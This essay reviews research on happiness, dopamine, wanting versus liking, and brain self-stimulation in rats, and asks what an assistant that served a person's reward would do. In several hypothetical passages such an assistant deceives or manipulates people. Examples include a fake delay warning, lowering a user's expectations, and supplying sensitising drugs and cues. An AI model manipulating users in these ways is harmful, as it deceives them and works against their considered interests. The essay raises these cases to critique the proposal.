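If the two weights were equal, the expectation would cancel out, as it does in the total of the errors. Because w₃ is larger, expecting more from a gamble makes a person less happy with any given result. Winning nothing lowered happiness if the alternative was winning £2, and raised it if the alternative was losing £2. Before the result, though, a good prospect made people happier, even when they never learned the outcome.

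Rutledge and colleagues note that an airline could exploit this by announcing a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay before announcing the real delay of one hour. Their model predicts that the average passenger would end up happier than if there had been no news at all. If each hour counts as −1 and the alternative to six hours is no delay, the warning creates an expectation of −3, and the real delay then produces an error of +2. If errors weigh twice as much as expectations, the overall effect is −3 + (2 × 2) = +1. An assistant scored on the plain sum of prediction errors would gain nothing from the scare, since −3 + 2 = −1, the same as announcing the one-hour delay honestly. But an assistant scored on how happy the passengers said they were once they knew the real delay would have a reason to frighten them first.

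The main finding has held up well. Rutledge and colleagues repeated it with 22 people who could see their earnings the whole time, 21 people who saw the results of only some gambles, and 18,420 people who played for points on their phones. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists one preregistered replication, in which Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) mostly confirmed the results.

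The link between happiness and dopamine is weaker. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives a lot of dopamine, rose and fell with the same expectations and errors, and it predicted later happiness ratings. But a statistical test found no significant evidence that this activity carried the effect of events on happiness. When the volunteers were about to give their ratings, happiness correlated with activity in a different region, the right anterior insula. Rutledge and colleagues also cite evidence that increasing dopamine with a drug does not by itself improve healthy people's mood. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, raising dopamine in a later experiment amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness. If both findings are right, an assistant could not make someone happy just by raising her dopamine, because something good would also have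 to happen to her.

It is also unclear whether prediction errors about reward are the ones that matter. In the gambling task, nothing that happened on one turn helped the player on the next. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a task in which people had to learn how likely each option was to pay, while the size of the payment varied independently. Happiness followed errors about the probability, which people could learn from, but not errors about the reward. On this evidence, a surprise bonus may do little for a person's mood if she learns nothing about her prospects from it. Other people's luck matters too. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016), people were less happy on average when they and a partner got unequal results, even when they did better than the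 partner.

An assistant would struggle to keep a user's momentary happiness high, because the effect of good events wears off within a few choices and her expectations rise to match whatever the assistant provides. Rutledge and colleagues connect this to the "hedonic treadmill", the finding that people adapt to lasting changes in their circumstances. The assistant could keep improving things, which gets harder, or keep her expectations low, which would make her less happy while she waited. She might also reasonably prefer a life with high hopes and some disappointments, and asking how happy she feels right now would not reveal that.

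### Habituation may be part of reward itself

One response is to have the assistant serve reward and ignore prediction error. If reward depends only on the bun, the person's expectations do not affect it. But *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) gives a reason to think that a well-designed reward function might itself depend on expectations.

They used the approach of Singh and colleagues, searching for the reward function that makes a simple learning agent do best at a task set by its designer. The agents had to find food in a grid of squares, and an agent scored one point for each step it spent at the food. The reward they learned from was a weighted sum of three parts:

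f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The first part is the task's reward, r. The second is r minus Q, the reward the agent had learned to expect from the action, so a reward shrinks as the agent gets used to it (habituation). The third compares r with a fixed aspiration level, ρ (rho).

In a seven-by-seven grid where the food stayed put, agents that learned only from the task's reward scored 1,322 on average over 2,500 steps, while agents that learned only from the comparison scored 2,097. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives −0.95 on every empty square, so it soon prefers squares it has not tried and finds the food quickly. An agent without an aspiration level has no reason to prefer new squares, so it wanders until it finds the food by chance.

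Habituation was most useful when the food moved. Over 5,000 steps, with the food changing corners every 1,250, the ordinary agents scored 840, agents with habituation alone 1,483, agents with comparison alone 2,669, and agents with both 2,846. An ordinary agent that gets a reward of 1 on every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, comes to value the food square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and it takes a long time to unlearn that value after the food disappears. An agent with both habituation and comparison values the square at only about 1, and finding no food there falls far short of what it expected, so it soon leaves to look elsewhere.

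Dubey and colleagues also explored treating the reward an agent learns from as its happiness, an assumption they admit is simplistic. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would then be happy on every empty square, since 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, and would most likely never discover the food. Agents with very high aspirations were miserable and performed badly. The agents that found the most food had moderate aspirations and were moderately unhappy.

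In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent back to the start, too much comparison led some agents to assign such low values to the starting squares that they took a needlessly long route to the food. Adding habituation prevented this, because an agent that expects a square to be very bad gets a better result than it predicted when the square is merely empty.

If human reward works like this, serving the reward function does not avoid the problem with prediction errors. An assistant could raise a woman's reward by finding her a better job or by persuading her to expect less from the one she has, and persuasion might well be easier. This is a problem for Butlin's proposal, which depends on a life high in reward being a good life. If she gave up her ambitions, her life could be high in reward even though she had lost a great deal.

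The simulations do not show that human reward works this way. Dubey and colleagues chose the three parts in advance, and their agents explored crudely, which left comparison a lot to improve. They did find that comparison does more than start an agent off with optimistic estimates, a simple way to encourage exploration. Evolution could plausibly have favoured something similar, given how readily people get used to good fortune. But this habituation could also come from the learning process, with reward itself staying the same.

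### Does dopamine encode prediction error at all?

Jeong and colleagues reject the usual account of dopamine, on which it signals reward prediction error. They propose that an animal learns by searching its memory, after a reward, for events that came before the reward more often than chance would explain. It treats those events as possible causes. On their model, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. They call the quantity dopamine signals ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". Their simulations reproduce many of the classic results that researchers had taken as evidence for prediction error, so those results cannot show which account is right.

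They therefore designed eleven tests on which the two theories disagree, and measured dopamine release in part of the mouse nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine encodes prediction error, the response should be largest at first and then shrink a little as the mice learn that sugar is common there. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response probably didn't grow because they were slow to discover that they liked sugar. The response was also larger after a longer wait, whereas a prediction-error model implies a larger response when a drop comes sooner than expected.

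Other tests used a sound that came three seconds before the sugar. Over training, the dopamine response to the sound peaked before the mice began to lick in anticipation, although the prediction-error account says the two should develop together. When Jeong and colleagues lengthened the delay to nine seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly. When the sugar stopped, the sound kept triggering dopamine release long after the mice had stopped licking in anticipation. If people are similar, an assistant that served dopamine might take someone past a bakery she knows has closed, because the sight of it still triggers dopamine release.

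Defenders of prediction error have replied with experiments of their own. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a paper that supports ANCCR, describes one by Qian and colleagues in which a cue still led reliably to a reward, but the animals also got extra rewards at other times. The extra rewards weakened the original association more when they came unannounced than when a different cue preceded them. Qian and colleagues concluded that animals predict forwards from cues. The difference is hard for ANCCR to explain, because an animal that only looked back from each reward would find the original cue missing in both cases. *Memory erasure* replies that animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as alike, in which case "some cue" still precedes every reward when the extra ones are announced. This is possible, but it requires an added assumption, and supporters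 of prediction error can defend their theory in similar ways by changing what the animal is supposed to keep track of.

The timing of rewards may be harder for the standard models to explain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, the amount mice learned from each pairing of a cue and a reward increased in proportion to the time between rewards. If rewards come every ten minutes instead of every minute, mice learn ten times as much from each one, so they learn the same amount in an hour. In standard models, more pairings in an hour produce more learning. A retrospective model explains the result, but a prediction-error model would need an additional reason why mice learn more from each reward when rewards are rare.

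Other dopamine signals look more like value. Dopamine sometimes ramps up as an animal gets closer to a reward. Researchers interpret these ramps as the value of the current situation, as a prediction error under extra assumptions, or as a sign that the animal's actions are causing the reward. In mice, the ramps appear only when the gap between trials is short compared with the trials.

Other researchers accept that dopamine encodes errors but deny that the errors are only about reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of dopamine release in rats that were learning which neutral cues went together, before any reward was involved. Dopamine followed the rats' errors in predicting those cues, and later their errors in predicting reward. *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory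 components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which animals received a reward first and a cue afterwards. The animals normally learned from this sequence, but not if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons when the cue appeared. The paper concludes that dopamine is a general teaching signal and not a signal of value.

In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons as the rats learned that one event followed another. If this activation worked like δ in the standard equation, it should have made the earlier event more valuable to the rats. Instead, the rats learned to associate that event with whatever came next, whether or not it was a reward.

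The summation result holds for δ on any of these views, but it describes dopamine only if dopamine encodes δ. If Jeong and colleagues are right, an assistant could get a larger dopamine response to each treat by making the person wait longer for it. If dopamine responds to errors in predicting anything, the assistant could raise dopamine by making the person's surroundings harder to predict, such as by moving the furniture every night.

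## Are wanting and liking separate in the brain?

Dopamine affects how hard an animal will work for a reward. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, concluded from their experiments that dopamine makes animals want rewards and that other brain chemicals make animals like them. They had previously believed, as many people do, that dopamine also produces the pleasure of getting a reward. If their conclusion is right, "serving the brain's reward" could mean serving either wanting or liking, and an assistant that served one would sometimes neglect the other.

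Liking is the pleasure reaction to a reward when it arrives. Wanting is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action, which Berridge and Robinson also call incentive salience. This sense is narrower than the everyday meaning. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish the pull from considered desires, which can conflict with it. A smoker who has decided to quit may still feel drawn to a cigarette when she sees someone light one.

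### Effort and faces

Researchers measure wanting by what an animal does to get a reward, such as how fast it runs to food, how much it eats or how hard it works. They also test its response to cues, and Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* mentions two ways of doing this. In one, a cue for food appears while the animal is already working, and the researchers measure how much harder it works. In the other, they record how often the animal approaches the cue itself, which rats will sniff and nibble as if it were food.

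Liking is harder to measure in an animal that cannot describe its feelings, so Berridge uses facial reactions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. The researchers send the liquid into the rat's mouth through a thin tube, film the reaction and play it back in slow motion to count these movements. Because the tube delivers the sugar, the rat tastes it whether or not it would have gone to get it.

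### Rats with almost no dopamine and mice with extra

Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change rats' facial reactions to sugar. Berridge had expected the rats to make fewer pleased faces, as they should if dopamine caused the pleasure of sweetness. He and his colleagues then injected rats with a poison that destroys dopamine neurons. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in their nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when sugar solution ran into their mouths, they reacted with as much pleasure as normal rats.

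The rats' reactions could also change, so the poison had not left them with a fixed response to anything sweet. Once trained to avoid the sweet taste, they gaped and shook their heads at it. A drug that makes food taste better without acting on dopamine increased their pleased reactions to a different sweet taste.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine is not responsible for the pleasure of rewards or for learning about them. The claim about learning conflicts with the prediction-error account, though the rats' new disgust at the sweet taste gives the claim some support. However, learning to avoid a taste may depend on a different system from learning where the food is. The claim about pleasure has much more direct evidence.

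In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña and colleagues (2003) tested how extra dopamine affects mice. Their mutant mice had only 10 per cent of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine away after neurons release it, which left 70 per cent more dopamine in the gaps between neurons. These mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice. On a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less, resisted distractions better and took fewer trials to learn. But they showed no more pleased reactions to the taste of sugar than ordinary mice did.

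*Putting desire on a budget* argues, however, that dopamine mainly changes how much energy an animal is willing to use. It cites experiments by Salamone and colleagues in which changing animals' dopamine did not change which food they preferred when both foods were freely available. The change affected their choices only when the better food took work to get. On this view, the mutant mice ran faster for sugar because they minded the running less, not because they wanted sugar more.

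On both views, dopamine doesn't add to the pleasure of eating. But the views have different implications for an assistant that measures a person's wants by her effort. If dopamine makes effort easier, the assistant would rate an energetic person as wanting everything badly and a tired one as wanting very little.

### Where opioids raise liking

Berridge's group has also found places in the brain, which it calls hedonic hotspots, where stimulation does increase liking. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and the group guesses that the human equivalent is about a cubic centimetre. They lie in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum (a region at the base of the forebrain to which the accumbens sends much of its output) and parts of the prefrontal cortex. When the researchers inject a droplet of an opioid drug into a hotspot, or activate its neurons with laser light, a rat's pleased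 reactions to a sweet taste can double or triple. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) report in *Dissecting components of reward* that anandamide, a substance the brain makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, more than doubles these reactions.

So the facial test can detect an increase in liking. This makes the result from the mutant mice more convincing, because their faces would probably have shown it if they had enjoyed sugar much more than usual.

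However, the separation is not symmetrical. Extra dopamine raises wanting without changing liking, but stimulating the hotspots raises liking and also makes animals approach food and eat more of it, as one would expect if animals usually want what they enjoy. Opioids therefore don't affect liking alone, though dopamine might affect wanting alone.

### A cue for a disgusting taste

On the simplest theory of wanting, an animal is drawn to a cue because good things have followed it before. The cue's pull would then be its learned value, and nobody would need a separate concept of wanting. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with a cue that nothing good had ever followed. (Mike Robinson is not the Robinson of the addiction theory.)

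Researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the walls of a cage. One lever, together with a sound, always came before a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar solution, and a third was followed by neither. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever whenever it appeared. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

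After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a salt shortage, a state laboratory rats never normally experience. The next day, they presented the salt lever without delivering any salt. The rats went straight to the lever and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it, even though the salt solution had tasted disgusting every time they had tried it. They pressed the lever more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

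Mike Robinson and Berridge explain this with an equation that adds the animal's present state to what it has learned. In a simplified form it is:

Ṽ(s_t) = r_t + log κ + γV(s_{t+1})

Here Ṽ is the pull of the cue, r_t is the value the animal has learned to associate with it, and γV(s_{t+1}) is the discounted value of what comes next. The new term, κ (kappa), represents the state of the body and brain at that moment. If the state is the same as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that this value is −2 and that nothing of value follows. If a salt shortage raises κ to 55, whose natural logarithm is about 4, the pull becomes −2 + 4 = +2, and the rat approaches a lever that it avoided the day before. Since the pull of the other levers did not change, κ must be able to rise for one cue and not for others, which the equation describes but does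 not explain in terms of the brain.

An assistant that acted on the rat's learned value for the lever would have kept the lever away just when the rat needed salt. Any version of the reward proposal that relies on learned value has this problem. In this experiment, the rat's attraction to the lever was a better guide to what it needed than its memories were.

But the rats wanted something they would enjoy. When the researchers later gave them the salt solution, the rats made 40 times as many pleased reactions as on any previous day, and fewer than half as many disgusted ones. More than 80 per cent of them had made pleased faces at the lever before tasting anything. The experiment therefore separates wanting from remembered pleasure, but not from present or future pleasure.

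Dopamine seems to follow the same change. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from rats' dopamine neurons as they tasted salt. In normal rats, the neurons' activity fell below its usual level, but in salt-deprived rats it rose higher than it had for sugar. The paper describes the neurons as encoding the rat's "appreciation" of the salt, which sounds like liking. But the salt-deprived rats also licked eagerly, so the activity could equally represent wanting. Because wanting and liking rose together, the recordings alone cannot show which one the activity represents.

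Mike Robinson and Berridge also mention older experiments in which rats that were short of salt did not return to an action that had once produced it until they had tasted salt again and found it good. A rat can therefore be drawn to a cue for something while its choices still depend on how bad that thing used to taste. If people work the same way, "what she wants right now" may have more than one answer even before she reflects on it.

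### Addiction and Parkinson's disease

Terry Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on the difference between wanting and liking. They argue that in some people, repeated use of a drug makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and its cues, even months or years after the person stops. The person wants the drug more, though the pleasure of taking it stays the same or declines. Someone who has finished detoxification and no longer expects to enjoy the drug much may still relapse when she meets an old cue. They do not claim that this happens to everyone who uses drugs. Only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many heavy drug users stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

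One experiment shows how far people's choices can depart from the pleasure they report. Cocaine users could press two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave a salt solution and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to have any detectable effect on the heart or on how the users felt. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but did not work for a real placebo.

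People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, are a human parallel to the rats. Some are apathetic about food, yet they rate sugar and milkshakes as just as pleasant as other people do. Treatment can cause the opposite problem. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) notes that drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors lead some patients to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively, often without reporting more enjoyment.

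Some addiction researchers disagree. Terry Robinson and Berridge quote a 2016 article in which Nora Volkow and colleagues attribute the fading euphoria of addiction to weaker dopamine release. That explanation makes sense only if dopamine contributes to pleasure.

### Drug trials in healthy people

Patients and drug users differ from other people in many ways, so Korb and colleagues tried to repeat the animal experiments with 131 healthy volunteers. Of these, 42 took amisulpride, which blocks some dopamine receptors, 44 took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 45 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

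On each trial a volunteer learned whether the reward on offer was chocolate-flavoured milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. She rated how much she wanted it and then squeezed a handle. The harder she squeezed, the better her chance of getting that reward instead of one she liked less. Afterwards she rated how much she had liked what she got. Electrodes on her face recorded activity in one muscle used in smiling and one used in frowning.

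The table gives effort as a percentage of the person's strongest squeeze. The last column shows whether people used the smiling muscle more (a positive number) or less (a negative one) for rewards they said they liked more.

| Group | Effort for milk | Effort for touch | Slope of smiling against liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 80.2 | 76.1 | +5.74 |
| Amisulpride | 75.0 | 78.3 | +0.56 |
| Naltrexone | 73.5 | 73.8 | −7.86 |

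The dopamine blocker and the opioid blocker naltrexone both reduced the effort people made for milk, but only naltrexone clearly changed how they smiled when they received the reward. This roughly matches the prediction from animal work that blocking dopamine should reduce wanting, while blocking opioids should reduce both wanting and liking.

The support is weak, though. The effect on smiling was not statistically significant after Korb and colleagues corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.09), although a separate Bayesian analysis supported it. The amisulpride group's slope lies between the other two and does not differ significantly from either, so the study does not show that the two drugs affect smiling differently. The dose of amisulpride was also near the bottom of the range that blocks dopamine's effects, and smaller doses can increase those effects. Neither drug changed how much people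 said they wanted or liked the rewards.

A related trial fits the theory less well. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, the opioid blocker naltrexone reduced people's wanting of rewards but not their liking, while amisulpride had no robust effect on behaviour. This still supports a distinction between wanting and liking, but the theory's main prediction was that naltrexone would reduce liking. The distinction has better support in people than the idea that wanting and liking each have their own chemical.

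### Pleasure in music

The clearest evidence that dopamine can affect human pleasure comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) had 27 people listen to music in three sessions. Before one session each person took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; before another, risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and before the third, a placebo. Comparing each person's results with their own under the placebo makes a small study more informative. The measures included chills, skin response and, according to the University of Barcelona's *DOPAMINE MODULATES REWARD EXPERIENCES ELICITED BY MUSIC*, willingness to spend money on the songs.

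Levodopa increased both pleasure and motivation, and risperidone reduced both. If dopamine affected only wanting, the drugs should have changed how much people would pay but not their enjoyment. Risperidone also acts on serotonin, so its effect might not be due to dopamine, but that would not explain levodopa's opposite effect.

Ferreri and colleagues suggest that dopamine may play a different or additional role in abstract pleasures. Much of the enjoyment of music may lie in anticipating what comes next, so that wanting the next phrase is part of liking the piece. Eating sugar involves less of this anticipation. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* cites recent evidence that opioid receptors are also involved in the response to pleasurable music.

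This result makes it risky to extend the findings on taste to everything people enjoy, though it does not refute the taste experiments, which researchers have repeated in several forms. Ferreri told PsyPost that even for music, the team could not conclude that taking dopamine would increase anyone's pleasure.

### Do facial reactions measure pleasure?

Nearly all the animal evidence about liking depends on facial movements, which might only prepare the animal to swallow or spit, without it feeling any pleasure or disgust. Licking the lips helps an animal take in food, and gaping helps it get rid of food.

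Berridge can reply that the reactions depend on how good a taste is for the animal at the time. The same salty liquid makes a rat gape on one day and lick its lips on another, depending on what its body needs, and drugs in the hotspots change the reaction to the same sweet taste. This rules out a fixed reflex but not a flexible one, because an animal that is short of salt has good reason to prepare to swallow it.

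Better evidence would come from people, who can report their pleasure while researchers record their faces. In Korb and colleagues' placebo group, people smiled more at rewards they said they liked more. Across the groups, the frowning muscle relaxed more after food participants had liked, but not after touch. Facial movements therefore provide some information about felt pleasure, but not enough to judge one person's pleasure on one occasion. People also smile for reasons other than liking. *Facial mimicry is not modulated by dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism* found that people's smiling muscles copy the expressions of faces on a screen, and that neither amisulpride nor naltrexone changes this.

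### Does liking have to be felt?

Some researchers would object that a reaction nobody feels cannot be pleasure. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear in rats, now holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling and that the only reliable way to assess one is to ask the subject. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, argues that emotions depend on human concepts, so a growling dog is almost certainly not angry. On either view, a rat's lip-licking shows at most that its brain has detected something sweet.

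Berridge replies that this applies a double standard. We have no proof of what other people feel either, and we accept their reports because we assume their minds are like ours. He also doubts that reports deserve so much trust. People often invent explanations for their own reactions, and paying attention to a pleasure can reduce it. Talk about feelings can also come from something that has none. In the 1970s some people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that turned their own statements into sympathetic questions.

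Berridge's main evidence for reactions without feelings comes from an experiment in which people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces did not change how people rated their mood. But thirsty people who had seen happy faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, while those who had seen angry faces poured and drank less and were willing to pay less. He concludes that the faces caused good or bad reactions that nobody felt.

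The experiment shows that something people did not notice affected their behaviour. It is weaker evidence for unfelt liking, because pouring, drinking and paying are all measures of wanting. Terry Robinson and Berridge cite the experiment as an example of unconscious wanting.

If liking can occur without any feeling, the evidence from the cocaine users is also weaker. A tiny dose might have produced liking they didn't feel, so their denials would not show that they wanted cocaine without liking it. Counting only felt pleasure as liking avoids this problem, but it makes the rats' faces much weaker evidence of liking. The rats' faces and the users' reports both support a distinction between wanting and something else, but that other thing may not be the same in both cases.

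An assistant's designer must settle whether liking can occur without being felt. If it can, an assistant could double a person's liking, by the best available measure, without changing the person's experience. Most people who find the reward proposal attractive presumably care about pleasure because of how it feels.

### Which signal should the assistant use?

Wanting and liking may usually match. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) says that they can differ, but that people normally want things according to how rewarding they are. It says the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, as in laboratory experiments or addiction to stimulants. Much of the evidence above fits this description, since it comes from poisons, mutations, injections and addictive drugs. For an assistant that orders groceries, what a person wants may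 be a good enough guide to what they will enjoy.

But the exceptions include some of the cases in which an assistant's choice matters most. An assistant that learns from behaviour learns mainly about wanting, because researchers measure wanting by what people choose, pay for and work for. If it watched the cocaine users, it would conclude that they valued the button they called worthless, and it would keep supplying the drug. An assistant that aimed to increase wanting, rather than satisfy it, would do worse, because it would have a reason to give people drugs that sensitise the dopamine system and then surround them with cues.

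An assistant that serves wanting can also do too little. A patient with Parkinson's disease who enjoys milkshakes but never goes to get one would seem from her behaviour not to like them. An assistant that served liking would bring her one. It would also stop supplying a drug that its user no longer enjoyed, unless stopping made the user feel worse.

Such an assistant would need a signal other than dopamine, and nobody has a good one. Opioid activity in the hotspots is the obvious candidate, but the evidence for it comes mostly from injections into rats, and the human hotspots are small and mostly deep in the brain. Smiles are easy to record but only loosely related to pleasure. Asking people is simpler, but in Korb and colleagues' study naltrexone seemed to change how people smiled without changing what they said. The assistant would have to decide which to trust when smiles and reports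 disagree.

The assistant would also have to predict liking, since it must act before the reward arrives. Records of past pleasure are not enough for this, as the salt experiment showed, and they are no help with a first experience. A post on the forum LessWrong, *wanting and liking*, gives the example of sexual desire, which people and other animals develop before they have had sex. An assistant that ignored wanting would lose some of its best evidence about what a person would enjoy.

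Even a perfect measure of liking would leave out things that people do for other reasons. Suppose a woman visits her father every Sunday. He no longer recognises her, and she does not enjoy the visits or feel drawn to them. She goes because she thinks he should have company. Nobody would call this a compulsion, though Sotala set aside wants without liking as closer to compulsions. It isn't wanting in Berridge's sense either, because he put the word in quotation marks to exclude considered desires like hers.

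She may get some satisfaction from visiting her father, or she might feel guilty if she stopped, and an assistant that served liking would take that into account. But if it could relieve her guilt, it would have a reason to do that and fill her Sundays with something more pleasant, even though she wants him to have a visitor.

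## What happens when the reward system is stimulated directly?

Russell remarks that a person with electrical access to her reward system would probably stimulate it until she died, which matches a well-known story about rats. *What is wireheading*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that some of the rats pressed a button until they died of hunger or thirst. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* attributes the story to a 1954 experiment and claims that the rats "eventually died from exhaustion". This claim is wrong about the 1954 experiment, though a later experiment comes closer to it.

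### The first rats

James Olds was a young psychologist at McGill University with almost no experience of brain surgery. Norgren (2015) recalls in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds aimed his first electrode at a rat's midbrain and put it much too far forward. When he switched on a small current each time the rat visited one corner, it kept going back there. In an account reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), Olds says the rat returned several times on the first day, then wandered off and fell asleep.

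Olds later starved this rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped runway with food at the end of both arms. He stimulated it halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there without going on to the food. It died before he finished testing it, but Norgren does not attribute its death to the stimulation.

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) describes an experiment in which 15 rats could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, each rat had the current available for three hours a day and for 6 to 12 hours in all. The current was also turned off for half an hour each day. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and calculated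 the share in which the rat pressed the lever at least once.

| Site of the electrode | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Four other sites, one rat each | 4 | 0–11% | 3–14% |

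The septal area, near the front of the brain, gave the clearest results. Rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, part of the hearing system, avoided the lever when it delivered stimulation. Each rat's score was the percentage of 30-second intervals in which it pressed the lever at least once, so one press in an interval counted the same as fifty. A rat could score 92% with about 110 well-spaced presses in an hour. Olds and Milner still judged the reward's control over septal rats to be "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in earlier animal experiments, as quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

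None of these 15 rats pressed until it died. They ate normally outside the box, and the researchers killed them all after the tests to locate the electrodes in their brains.

### Some rats slow down

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how fast rats pressed a pedal and for how long. With no current, a rat pressed about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, the rate was about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain, often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and as high as 7,000 in one part of the midbrain. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s, gives 10,000 an hour for the best sites, or nearly three presses a second.

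These rates do not measure how much pleasure the rats felt. Olds inferred that the top rate at a site probably depends on how many responsive cells surround the electrode's tip. He also worried that the rats might not be seeking the current at all, and that each shock might just provoke another press in an animal shut in a small box with nothing else to do.

To check, he had hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They evidently remembered the stimulation overnight and went to get it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

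When Olds left the current available for a day or two, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the lever for as long as they physically could. One rat pressed it more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours. It then slept, and resumed at the same rate when it woke.

Rats with septal electrodes behaved quite differently. One pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or all 24, which Olds took as genuine satiation. So rats did not press without limit at the site that produced the most striking results in 1954, and the effect of stimulating "the reward system" depends heavily on where in it the electrode is.

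The first rat that Olds tested with a lever pressed it about every five seconds. When he cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single free shock was enough to start it pressing again. Each stimulation may therefore create part of the desire for the next, although the maze rats did not need a shock to get started.

### Pressing instead of eating

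The best support for the story is *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). Hungry rats had access for a limited time each day to two bars, one that delivered food and one that delivered brain stimulation. Some chose stimulation over food to the point of starvation.

The time limit matters a great deal. If a rat can press all day, an hour spent eating takes up only a small part of its time for stimulation. If food and stimulation are available only in the same short session, eating uses up some of the little time it has to press. A rat presumably cannot foresee that it will starve in a week if it skips today's meal. In *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) made stimulation, food and water available around the clock for weeks. Their rats pressed a great deal, but they also ate,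 slept and maintained their weight.

Hunger may even have made the choice harder for Routtenberg and Lindy's rats. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when the current came on also pressed for it at a high rate, and that food deprivation often increased the pressing considerably. At such a site, a rat that skips a meal to press will want to press more the next day. This would not apply to every electrode. Thompson describes a 1971 study in which Olds and two colleagues used much finer electrodes and found that some spots produced only eating, some only drinking, and others only self-stimulation.

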